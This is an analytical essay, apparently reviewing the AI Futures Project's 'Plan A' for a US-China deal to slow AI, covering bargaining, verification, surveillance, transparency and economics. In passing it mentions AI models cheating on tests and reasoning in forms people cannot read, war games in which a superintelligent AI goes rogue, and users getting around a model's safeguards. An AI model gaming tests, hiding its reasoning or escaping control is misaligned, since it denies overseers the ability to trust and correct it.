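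1a3orn doubts that China is losing, or that it would think so if it were. American AI models are perhaps eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. Fear of falling behind would lead China to negotiate only if the American lead lasts, AI improves so fast that eight months is decisive, and Chinese leaders notice in time. 1a3orn is unsure about all three conditions.

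Kokotajlo conceded that his argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of months could be fatal. But he said the United States would then be more likely to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind usually has more reason to. 1a3orn accepted this. Both governments would still have to want the deal in the same year. When asked which was less likely to want a deal, Kokotajlo leaned towards the United States, because it is ahead.

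### When no terms suit both

Friedman's main objection is that a shared danger doesn't settle who gets what. Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, and he thinks those are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that protected a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. If the least one side would accept is more than the other would grant, inspections can't make a deal possible, because there is no bargaining range.

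A simple model shows when that happens. Suppose the two countries are dividing 100 points of influence over future AI. If they race, the winner gets all 100, unless the race ends in catastrophe and both get nothing. If they make a deal, they avoid the catastrophe and split the points. Each government will sign only if its share is at least as many points as it expects to get from racing. The numbers are invented. In every row, the United States gives itself an 80% chance of winning a race that doesn't end in catastrophe.

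| China's view of its own chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe, according to the US | Risk of catastrophe, according to China | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Points to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 64 | 16 | 20 |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 64 | 40 | None (4 short) |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 40 | 47.5 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 5% | 50% | 76 | 25 | None (1 short) |

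In the first row, both governments think the United States would probably win, and a deal is still possible. The American lead only means that Washington would demand most of the points. In the second row, China thinks its chances are even. The shares the two governments expect to get by racing add up to more than the total available, so they race even though both see a one-in-five chance of disaster. Given how likely each thinks it is to win, both would have to put the risk of disaster above about 23% before any deal could work.

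In the fourth row, the two countries reach a deal even though only the United States is frightened, but the Americans have to give a confident China about half of the points. Plan A describes roughly this kind of deal, and an American president would struggle to defend it to anyone less frightened. In the last row, only China is frightened, and the two countries reach no deal.

The model leaves out a lot, including that leaders may care more about being ahead of each other than about their own share, and that nobody can hand over influence in exact amounts. Still, it suggests that Friedman is right about Plan A's terms if Washington isn't very worried, but too pessimistic if a serious incident frightens it.

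Kokotajlo is counting on fear of this kind. His group has run about 100 war games, and in a fair number of them the United States and China agreed to unplug their data centres. They usually did so too late, after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue.

The two sides could also bargain over export controls. At the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and the talks made little progress. A negotiator might propose that the United States ease its chip controls in return for China accepting limits on dangerous AI. But the same chips would help China in a race if the deal later failed, so Washington would see them as both a concession and a risk. Kokotajlo has no strong opinion about such trades and invites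 anyone who finds Plan A too conciliatory to propose tougher terms.

Terms that suit both governments in 2029 might not suit them five years later. In the first row of the table, China would accept as little as 16 points. If several years of published research raised its chance of winning a race to 45%, it would expect 36 points from racing and could demand new terms. An American negotiator would foresee this and might refuse to sign. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Plan A's threat to destroy new compute only partly solves it, because a country that left the agreement would keep everything it had learned.

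### The 2031 dispute

After signing the deal, governments would still have to decide which kinds of AI training to allow. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let an AI system pick up new skills on the job from a small amount of data. Because companies publish their research, people all over the world notice and start to argue about it. The method could be worth a lot of money. But inspectors judge whether a model is safe by studying it before release, and that would mean little if the model kept learning afterwards. The idea would also be valuable to a covert project.

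Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators and outside assessors want to ban it. The dispute reaches the US president, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, the Consortium bans whatever most countries consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

1a3orn considers this only half of a deal, because countries sign agreements to narrow what they have to fight about. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, has a dispute procedure that is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. Plan A describes in detail how each side could wreck the other's new industry, but it offers only a phone call for settling disputes before that point. 1a3orn asks whether this would lead to regular crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

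Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thinks it chose well. He said he would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. Even without one, he argued, the world would be significantly better than it is now if governments could see each other's research and work things out case by case, however imperfectly.

1a3orn answered that the missing structure makes governments less likely to sign. To avoid a vague and uncertain danger from AI, an official in Beijing or Washington would be accepting the definite danger of a rival able to cripple the economy at will. 1a3orn also doubts that smaller democracies would have much say in the Consortium, since China would object to any arrangement in which they could outvote it.

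The rejoinder is good. Kokotajlo may be right that an unstructured deal would be better than no deal, but the official has to decide beforehand and will want to know what happens the first time the two sides disagree. The WTO is an awkward model, however. The United States has blocked the appointment of judges to its appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

1a3orn suspects that any procedure one side accepted would be unacceptable to the other. A mutual veto might avoid this problem. A disputed method would stay off limits until both governments approved it, and a joint panel would have a fixed period to study the evidence. In the scenario's 2031 dispute, the veto would have led to the same ban, but everyone would have known the interim rule before the phone call. The obvious drawback is that the United States could block any Chinese advance on the pretext of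 safety. China would have the same power over American companies, which might restrain both governments or leave them deadlocked.

### What the precedents show

Alexander cites the START treaties and the Iran nuclear deal to show how long such agreements last. These agreements also show how governments handle disputes.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. A joint commission met to discuss complaints, and neither country could outvote the other. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The commission had worked for years while both governments wanted the treaty, but it had no remedy when Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

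The 2015 deal with Iran came closer to what 1a3orn asks for. A complaint went to a joint commission and could then go to foreign ministers, with deadlines of a few weeks. If that failed, the complaining country could turn to the United Nations Security Council. The old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member friendly to Iran couldn't block them with a veto. But the United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits. This is strong evidence for Friedman's view that monitoring can catch a violation but can't give a government a reason to stay in an agreement.

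Both agreements also limited things that inspectors could count, such as warheads, centrifuges and kilograms of uranium. Plan A's rules on chips also limit something countable, but its rules on training methods do not, and the 2031 dispute is about a training method.

Kokotajlo himself compares Plan A with two other cases. One is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which leading powers accepted some restraint to get a deal. He thinks the case for restraint is stronger with AI, because a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it, and a president can't use them to become dictator at home. The other is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. He imagines hundreds of officials in each government calling each other constantly, as allied staffs did even while the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. Such close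 contact would suit a deal with few written rules. But American and Chinese officials don't yet agree that there is an enemy, as the wartime allies did, and even that alliance broke down soon after its victory.

### Evidence that officials have to believe

Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that, with auditors in place, "both sides will know if the other is defecting". But someone still has to convince a president, and officials can interpret the same warning differently.

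Suppose monitoring equipment at a Chinese data centre raises an alarm 90% of the time when someone is cheating and 10% of the time when nobody is. After an alarm, an official who had thought there was a 5% chance of cheating should raise that estimate to 32%, since 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 0.32. A colleague who had started at 50% should raise it to 90%. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same alarm, but the first may ask for another inspection when the second wants to send troops.

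Friedman adds that "trustless" verification still requires plenty of trust. Each government has to trust the other's original count of its own chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and whoever decides what qualifies as evidence. It also has to believe that the other side's inspectors aren't there to spy.

Governments have had long arguments over large physical objects too. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. Officials can also be too quick to believe an accusation, as American and British leaders were about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Auditors from countries outside the rivalry might help, and Kokotajlo suggests Singapore and Switzerland. The rival governments would have to agree beforehand to accept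 the auditors' findings, even unwelcome ones.

### What a president could actually do

Even a wise American government would have only its existing legal powers. Friedman points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls federal spending, courts hear property claims, and states influence power supply and construction. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, as Barack Obama did with Iran, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

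He also argues that states are good at particular tasks, and that fear doesn't make them good at others. China can direct companies and build quickly, but it is badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure about its army. The United States has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, and Plan A needs both countries to do all of these things.

Kokotajlo thinks governments can move faster than critics expect. He says the Trump administration went from fiercely opposing AI licensing to stopping the deployment of a Claude model over fears that users could get around its safeguards. This is a fair example of a sudden reversal, but stopping one product is a much smaller task than running an inspection regime for a decade. His later idea of regulating at home first, then inviting China to match it, would help more, because Congress would have passed the laws and agencies would have had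 some practice before the negotiations. He also thinks Chinese companies depend heavily on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China as well.

Another objection, from a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, is that the government never considers taking over the AI companies. The reader expects candidates in an election dominated by AI to compete by making bigger promises, and public ownership is the simplest one to make. The country has taken drastic measures before, such as banning alcohol. The reader also argues that a deal with China is incompatible with private ownership, because leaders who believe in superintelligence wouldn't leave it in private hands, and those who don't have no reason to make a deal.

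The legal argument is weaker than the political one. The reader cites the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president require companies to fill government orders first and direct the supply of scarce materials. Taking ownership of a company goes beyond those powers, and when Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress could pass a new law allowing it. The claim that a deal rules out private ownership is also too strong, since governments let private companies run nuclear power stations and build missiles under strict rules.

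Kokotajlo sees nationalisation as a danger. He told Lawfare that if all the leading companies are in one country, its government could take them over and one man would control all the AI. That explains why the authors wouldn't recommend nationalisation, but not why no candidate in the scenario's 2028 election proposes it. The assumption of good choices covers only the United States. If Beijing took over China's companies, the Chinese regulator would be judging its own government's project, and Americans would have less confidence in its verdicts.

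### The countries in between

Friedman complains that the proposal treats Canada and Mongolia, the proposed hosts for Chinese and American data centres, merely as convenient locations. A Canadian government would have to tell voters that American troops might one day cross the border to seize buildings, and that it was consenting to this years in advance. That would be hard to do after the American president repeatedly talked in 2025 about making Canada the 51st state. Mongolia's only neighbours are China and Russia, and it sells most of its exports to China, so it could hardly be neutral in a dispute about whether China may storm an American site.

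Any host could also threaten to close the sites when it wanted something, so more governments could break the deal. Countries that make the chips or the machines used to produce them, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, could do the same. Friedman quotes the authors' view that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy", but expects these countries to bargain over access, exemptions and security guarantees.

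### Diplomacy since July 2026

Friedman would start much smaller, with crisis hotlines, shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities, limited inspections of civilian data centres and concessions that either side could take back, leaving Plan A as a possible distant endpoint. Some cooperation on this smaller scale already existed when *AI 2040* came out. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) notes that the United States and China reached an agreement in November 2024 on AI in nuclear command and control, which could lead to talks on other military uses. Tsinghua CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019. The two have also published reports on terminology, which would be useful in drafting a ban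 on continual learning.

In August, Ian Bremmer, the founder of GZERO Media, warned that AI and chips could break the truce between the United States and China (GZERO Media, 2026). On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US government calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*).

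An incident channel closely resembles the hotline on Friedman's list. A channel and a dialogue don't commit either country to slowing anything down, which Trump has ruled out for now. He said the next day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. This fits Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade*, which expected small economic agreements in 2026 and no grand bargain, partly because it thought Beijing wouldn't risk major concessions to a president with limited time left in office. The scenario partly avoids that problem by having a new president make the offer in 2029, though Beijing could still worry about the 2032 election.

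Forecasters were already doubtful in August 2025, when Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) showed a 17% chance of such a treaty by 2030 and 36% by 2040. The question covered any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, including ones far weaker than Plan A. The top of Plan A's own range looks optimistic compared with that 17%, unless that range includes informal agreements that wouldn't qualify as treaties.

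Kokotajlo had changed his estimate of the plan's chances by 3 August, when he spoke to Lawfare. He was especially encouraged that, since publication, about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other governments, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. This suggests he raised his estimate, but the petition and endorsements are evidence about American companies and provide little evidence of what Beijing would accept.

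## State power, privacy and research transparency

If the United States and China signed, each government would gain new powers over its own citizens as well as its rival. It would know where nearly every AI chip in the country was, have monitoring equipment in the data centres and decide which kinds of training to allow. The AI Futures Project designed Plan A partly to stop a few people from using AI to take control of everyone else, but several critics think the plan would give governments the means to do so.

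### Breaches of the deal and abuses of power

In a critique quoted at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, Krier says the plan treats concentrated power as something only AI companies are guilty of. He argues that states have enabled the worst horrors of the past more often than commerce has, so moving control from companies to governments doesn't solve the problem. He objects to network taps and to a power to shut down 90% of training compute because a government could use both for other purposes. An appendix to the plan discusses abuse but doesn't persuade him. He calls the inspection system "basically designed to detect defection from the plan, rather than prevent abuse".

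An American agency could use the monitoring equipment to read what journalists ask their AI assistants without breaking any promise to China. The Chinese auditors are there to check that nobody is training a forbidden model, which this surveillance would not involve. Even if they noticed it, they might say nothing, since the Chinese government would want the same freedom at home. Friedman criticizes the plan for ignoring the possibility that AI could further concentrate power in China's party-state.

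In a post that thezvi quotes, Naam says the plan's proposals violate "at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments". The First Amendment protects speech and the Fourth bars unreasonable searches. A ban on new open-weight models limits what people may publish, and taps in data centres could let officials search private conversations without suspecting anyone in particular.

"Spirit" is a sensible word because the law is unsettled. American courts have long given people little Fourth Amendment protection for records they hand over to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant for a phone company's records of where a customer has been. Conversations with an AI assistant can reveal at least as much, but it isn't clear that the same rule would cover them.

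Naam accepts that Plan A is intended to be anti-authoritarian, and he favours outside audits of AI companies. thezvi thinks Naam's comparison with 20th-century dictatorships is hyperbolic, and replies that Americans already put up with income tax reporting, the war on drugs and the Covid lockdowns. Those examples show that a free country can survive intrusive rules, but they don't justify adding another, and thezvi would like to roll many of them back. He is more convincing when he says that Naam compares Plan A with a world in which AI advances rapidly and nothing goes badly wrong, which almost everyone would prefer to Plan A if it were available.

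Buterin distinguishes ways of stopping AI that hurt everyone, including whoever uses them, from ways that let the people in charge cut off those they dislike while exempting themselves. Under mutually assured compute destruction, for example, a government that destroys its rival's new data centres can expect to lose its own. Buterin considers the first kind much less dangerous and credits Plan A for choosing it. But a network tap belongs to the second kind, because an official can read a critic's conversations without exposing any of his own.

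### What would stay private

1a3orn makes the most detailed privacy objection. Under Plan A, almost all AI services run in data centres where, 1a3orn says, governments would be physically able to read users' requests and the answers by tapping the optical cables. The plan protects privacy through zero-data retention, which means running an AI service without storing the requests or the answers. But the plan also sets worldwide limits on how much compute can run that way. The table shows what those limits amount to if companies use every category in full.

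| Service | Worldwide cap, in H100-equivalents | Share of the total | Spread over 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full zero-data retention | 100,000 | 0.0001% | One chip per 80,000 people |
| Partial zero-data retention | 100 million | 0.1% | One chip per 80 people |
| No zero-data retention | 100 billion | 99.9% | 12.5 chips per person |

Only one-millionth of the compute would run with full privacy. This worries 1a3orn because, in the scenario, everything important passes through AI. Companies would use it to get business advice, engineers to design products, and candidates to plan campaigns. If the governing party could read its opponents' strategy, elections would be much less fair, even if officials never arrested anyone.

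The share of compute makes the problem look worse than it is for ordinary conversation, which needs far less compute than running a factory. Suppose one chip can handle 100 conversations at once (an invented figure). The 100,000 chips could then serve 10 million people at a time, or 960 million people a day if each chatted for 15 minutes and use were spread evenly around the clock. But in the scenario's 2030s, people would want AI agents working for them all day. At 100 agents per chip, only one person in 800 could have a private one.

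The shares also depend on how many chips the world has. With a total of 300 million H100-equivalents, the partial category alone could cover a third of all use. The fully private share would be only about one part in 3,000, and it would shrink as the industry grew.

The plan calls the partial form "probabilistic", which suggests a provider would keep a random sample of conversations. If it kept one in 100, someone who had 500 conversations in a year would have a 99% chance that at least one was kept. A sample is far less intrusive than a complete record, though it might still make people careful about what they asked.

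The plan allows full privacy only for models behind the frontier, so a candidate who wanted a confidential adviser would have to accept a weaker one than the government's. Data centres would have to keep logs of riskier work, such as building robots or studying dangerous diseases. Guards would carry those logs, and some ordinary conversations, to the research data centres for safety researchers to study.

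Finally, 1a3orn argues that privacy is "detachable", because a government could quietly end zero-data retention and the slowdown would continue as before. Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop a country from leaving the deal, but nothing comparable to protect privacy. 1a3orn concludes that Plan A expresses only a hope that privacy will survive and includes no way to ensure it.

### Whether governments have this power already

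In its response to Krier, the project says he underestimates what governments can do now. It claims that the American government can already see what happens in a data centre if it wants to. A president can use the Defense Production Act against a company or block a model with export controls. On this view, the taps would mostly let the public and foreign governments see what the American government can see today.

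Someone who commented on the response objected that a president who tried to seize control of a company would use up a lot of political capital and might lose in court, as Truman did over the steel mills. A reader of 1a3orn's critique explained how direct government access to the hardware would affect privacy. At present, the government can make an AI company hand over recorded conversations if it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing. A dishonest official can lie about the reason but still has to ask the company, which may refuse or go to court. With direct access, the official could get the conversations without having to give a reason to anyone outside the government.

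The answer about spreading power also mixes up two kinds of information. Plan A would publish how companies train their models, which outsiders could use to check for hidden biases. That wouldn't reveal whether an agency is reading users' conversations, which Plan A rightly would not publish.

The American government collected records of most domestic phone calls for years before Edward Snowden leaked the programme in 2013. Judges on a secret court had approved it, but the public didn't know about it. The project could reasonably cite this as proof that governments already have a great deal of access, but it also shows that existing oversight is a weak foundation for a larger system.

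In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander responds to a different fear, that inspectors would search people's homes. Plan A mainly regulates specialised chips that cost around $40,000 each, so nobody would need a licence for a phone or a laptop. Wiring together hundreds of ordinary chips is a poor substitute, because they have too little memory and communicate too slowly. This should ease the fear of home searches, but it doesn't address 1a3orn's concern, which is about the data centre that the laptop connects to.

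The AI Futures Project gave 1a3orn two further replies. The first was that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. It argued that only a shutdown, Plan S, could seriously be considered less frightening. This is plausible if the alternative is one American company with a superintelligence and a close relationship with the White House. It is less convincing to someone who expects AI to progress slowly, because they would be accepting surveillance without gaining any protection.

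In their second reply, the authors conceded that they think Plan A would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with much more zero-data retention. If so, the low caps need a better defence. They presumably exist because people could misuse a private AI, or use one to help a covert project. The project could set the caps much higher and say how much risk that would add, so that readers could judge the trade-off.

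One of the plan's authors also acknowledged to a sceptical reader that Plan A involves governments in AI more than they are now, which he called a downside for anyone who expects them to use the power badly. He defended cap-and-trade schemes as the least intrusive way to regulate, since companies decide how to use their permits. This limits officials' control over the economy but not what they can read.

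### A version without the safeguards

A reader of the exchange with 1a3orn generalised the point that Plan A's privacy protections could be removed. Suppose Plan X would get the world through the arrival of superintelligence with power still widely spread. The reader argues that there will also be a Plan X*, identical except that the people carrying it out keep more power for themselves, and that anyone able to carry out X could carry out X* and would gain by doing so. Plan A without zero-data retention is one example of X*. The reader asks why China would choose Plan A over the version without the privacy, and thinks only a shutdown avoids the problem.

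The author who answered the reader agreed that AI tends to concentrate power, but said that a consortium of several governments, some of them real democracies, would be much less bad than a single global dictator. The reader had already conceded that voters could insist on the safeguards, but was very pessimistic that they would.

The argument is too broad, because it implies that no ruler would ever have accepted elections or independent courts. Many have, usually because other people could make refusing worse than accepting. A shutdown also has an X*, in which a government closes everyone else's AI projects and keeps a secret one.

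Plans do differ in how easily someone can get from X to X*. If zero-data retention is a setting on a server, an official can change it in an afternoon without telling anyone. If the treaty instead made secret retention a breach, and engineers sealed the monitoring devices so that the devices reported only whether the chips were training a model, the official would have to replace hardware in front of foreign inspectors. Engineers may not be able to build such a device, and the two governments could still agree to drop the rule. But under this arrangement, the inspectors' job would include checking that privacy was protected.

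### Total research transparency as a check on power

Total research transparency would make it harder for a company or government to train hidden loyalties into an AI. It would also make it harder for a regulator to hide that it was punishing companies it disliked, since judges and rival companies could see the research it claimed was dangerous.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, supports the idea after trying to assess AI companies without it. She helped run a months-long inquiry into the risk that companies lose control of their AI systems. Her team had to explain in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish mattered to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people can't read, but it couldn't ask for a detailed description of how the company trained the model. The companies' lawyers and press staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything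 before publication. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss what the team had learned. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner about any doors that might be unlocked.

If companies published everything, scientists could explore without knowing in advance what they were looking for. Enforcement would also be easier, because rival researchers could object when a company broke the spirit of a vague rule, and regulators wouldn't have to foresee every loophole. Cotra's view carries some weight because her employer does the outside auditing that full publication would partly replace. She still expects outside auditing to be the realistic outcome, because with full publication companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead.

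Even the design for full publication keeps model weights and most of the training data in a sealed database that no person can look at directly. Anyone can ask an AI to search the other records, including code and the models' written reasoning, and bid in an auction to have the results sent out. Everything that leaves becomes public. Outgoing data is limited to about one megabyte a second to make the weights harder to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so a thief who controlled the whole channel would need about 23 days to copy it. The limit would give people time to notice a theft but wouldn't prevent one by itself.

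Krier objects that companies won't look for better methods if they have to give them away. The authors call this "a feature, not a bug", because nobody can take back an algorithm after its discovery. They give the example of models that reason in code people can't read. Many researchers think these would be dangerous, but each company has a reason to develop them in case a rival does. If every rival could copy the result immediately, few would bother. (A reader on the Alignment Forum thought the authors overstated the effect, since the first company to use a method would still gain something.)

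But the sharing requirement would also cover research on safer methods. A company that found a way to make its models easier to understand would have to share it, so it would have little commercial reason to pay for the work. Governments would have to fund or require it. The paper also concedes that publication could encourage "safety theater", because a company that can't hide an embarrassing test result may decide not to run the test.

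Publication also spreads dangerous methods. The authors compare three arrangements and give rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak from each. They would like security experts to improve on these guesses.

| Arrangement | Who can examine the research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a secure site, who send out edited reports | 47% |
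| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site | 14% |

On these figures, moving from filtered to total transparency adds 20 percentage points to the leakage and lets the whole world check the regulators. The authors accept the extra leakage because bad regulation worries them more than covert projects do. Someone more worried about covert projects should choose a stricter arrangement. Starting with filtered transparency and opening up later would also be easier than doing the reverse.

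The slowdown could go ahead without total transparency, but the authors' answer to Krier depends on total transparency. Under filtered transparency, American auditors might share the political bias that a company was training into its model, and Chinese auditors might be too busy to notice it or might not care. If the authors give up full publication to get a deal, they will need another answer to the charge that governments would control AI in secret.

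### The ban on open-weight models

Plan A describes itself as closer to requiring open source than to banning it. Krier calls this misleading because the plan also bans new advanced open-weight models. Plan A responds that the main benefit of open software is that users can check it, and people can read the code that produced a model but not the model's weights. It also takes far less compute to strip the safeguards from a finished model than to train a new one from published code.

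Someone raised a good objection to the first half of that reply, saying they would rather have the weights to audit a model today. Researchers have more techniques for studying weights than for tracing bad behaviour back to training data. AI companies already search their data for habits such as cheating on tests, and their models still cheat. One of the plan's authors replied that he had the opposite intuition, but admitted that the response had overstated how much of the data outsiders would see. The plan lets outsiders buy time in the research data centres and experiment on models there, which would help if the data centres admit them.

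People may want a model's weights to check the model, to keep using it after a company or government cuts off their access, or to use it without being monitored. Publishing the training code gives people knowledge but not this independence, because they would still need a licensed data centre to use the code. CFG, whose scenarios don't assume a treaty, says open-weight models prevent power from concentrating but require strong defences against misuse.

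One reader doubted that the ban would make much difference to privacy, since few people run their own models. 1a3orn answered that a medium-sized company can run an open model on its own servers, and that individuals can buy access from firms that specialise in privacy. 1a3orn also compared open models to strong encryption. If enough people use it, using it doesn't look suspicious, and everyone else can switch to it if they need to.

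The reader expected companies under Plan A to compete on privacy, since they couldn't compete much on capability. European governments might build a trustworthy service because none of them would want the others reading its secrets. 1a3orn doubted that foreigners would get to use it. 1a3orn also called the chance that open models would remain available throughout an intelligence explosion without Plan A "pretty low". That answer weakens the claim that Plan A is unusually bad for privacy, but it isn't a reason to support the ban.

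The ban covers only new models, and people would keep the ones they have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which seeks a middle course between banning open-weight models and releasing them freely, reports that five of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. People move to newer models quickly, so the old ones would probably not be a good alternative for long. One commenter suggested a compromise in which companies publish some of their research and release some weights to universities and independent researchers. That would help with auditing, but most citizens would still depend on companies and governments for access.

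### Three questions for each power

People arguing over whether Plan A as a whole is authoritarian have mostly repeated the same points. It is easier to judge each power separately by asking who could misuse it, who would notice, and what would stop the misuse.

| Power | Who could misuse it | Who would notice | What would stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading people's conversations with AI | Police, intelligence agencies, technicians | Perhaps nobody, without a leak | Courts, if a victim found out |
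| Banning a training method | A regulator with favourites | Rival companies and academics, if the research is public | Courts, legislators and other governments |
| Training an AI to serve hidden interests | A company, or a government giving it orders | Outsiders studying the training records | Customers and foreign governments that refuse to use it |
| Cutting someone off from AI | A company or a government | The person cut off | Another provider, or an open-weight model if the plan allowed them |
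| Destroying a rival's new compute | Either government | Everyone | Fear of retaliation |

The plan concentrates on the last row. The first row is the weakest because the victim would have no way of knowing. Independent inspections for secret retention could strengthen it, as could a requirement that providers tell users when they store a conversation. One reader suggested giving this notice when a request touches on something dangerous, such as biological weapons, and having the provider delete the record if the request proved harmless.

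Some answers would also differ between the two countries. An American who learned that an agency had read her conversations could sue, tell a newspaper or vote against the government. In China the Party controls the courts and the press, so the last column would be nearly empty for anything the Party wanted to do. Foreign inspectors might be the only outsiders who noticed, and the deal as written does not require them to report it.

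## Checking the economic assumptions

Under Plan A, people would accept inspections, permits and less privacy in return for safety and a great deal of money. The AI Futures Project intends its account of the plan's effects as a prediction, so the claim about money needs evidence, just as the 2030 baseline does.

### Output and jobs

The largest figure is in a footnote that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's launch post. In it, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, if the footnote's "200x orders of magnitude" is a typo, as the reader assumed. Output would have to grow by an average of about 70% a year (200^(1/10) ≈ 1.70), doubling about every 16 months. It now grows by about 3% a year.

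In the scenario, American growth climbs to a little over 80% in 2033 and stays there until 2039. If world output grew 80% in each of those seven years, it would rise 61-fold. Growth in 2030–32 would then have to average 48% for the total increase to reach 200-fold. If world growth instead stayed at 3% until 2033 and then followed the scenario exactly, the total increase would be about 67-fold. A three-year delay therefore removes two-thirds of the 200-fold increase, so the exact figure is too sensitive to timing to rely on.

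In the scenario, 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036 or 2037, compared with about 60% of people over 16 today. Webull's news story *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* reports that the scenario has 60 million AI agents in 2033, all running continuously at 20 times human speed. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so those agents would do the work of roughly 5 billion full-time employees, about 30 times the American workforce. If they are as good as the scenario assumes, the loss of most office jobs is plausible, but the loss of manual jobs depends on robots.

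Krier, the Google DeepMind policy researcher, has posted a model in which people keep working because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is worse at everything. In the comments under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of the plan's authors replies that this fails if AI can make much more efficient use of the inputs people need. Land that feeds a worker could instead power machines that produce far more, so the worker's wage might not cover the food. Another commenter expects customers to pay extra for things made by people. That depends on taste, so forecasts of AI capability can't show whether it would keep 8% or 30% of people in work.

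### The dividend, and which dollars it is in

Published figures for the citizen's dividend differ. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, says it rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold increase in two years. The scenario, as Webull quotes it, starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035, a 22-fold increase in three years. Alexander may have used an earlier draft or a different price adjustment. The $1 million figure is safer to quote because it comes from the scenario itself.

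Both versions need care because Alexander adjusts his dollar figures for "extreme deflation". If prices fell by 95%, a cheque for $50,000 would buy what $1 million buys now, and he would report it as $1 million. This is a fair way to measure living standards if all prices fall together, but they wouldn't, because robots can make furniture almost free but can't make more land in Manhattan. A family whose rent hadn't fallen could buy as much furniture as a $1 million income buys now, but would still have only $50,000 from which to pay the rent. Alexander says the government would peg the dividend to compute, so that it rises with compute production.

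A similar problem affects the footnote's prediction that the average person's real wealth will also rise about 200-fold, because the population barely grows and because of the dividend. The arithmetic average would rise that much even if one person owned everything, so the dividend isn't a reason for the increase. The dividend does matter for the typical person's wealth, but the authors expect foreigners to get less of it than Americans.

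### Machines that build machines

In an ordinary economy, extra machines help less and less because there aren't enough people to run them. If AI and robots can do the people's work, a company can build its workers too, and those workers can build more robots, chip factories and power stations. A simple formula shows how fast such an economy could grow:

growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out

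If the economy reinvests half of its output and a tenth of its capital wears out each year, 70% growth requires each dollar of capital to produce $1.60 a year (0.5 × 1.6 − 0.1 = 0.7). A dollar of American capital, including houses and roads, now produces about 33 cents, which would give growth of only about 7%. The reinvestment and wear rates here are only illustrative, and the project's own model is more detailed.

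So the machines have to replace the workers and also earn back their cost in seven or eight months. This is somewhat plausible, because robots can work through the night, AI could redesign the factories, and an economy growing this way would prioritize building robots over houses. But it depends on how productive factories can become as well as on AI's intelligence, so evidence that AI is getting smarter only partly supports it.

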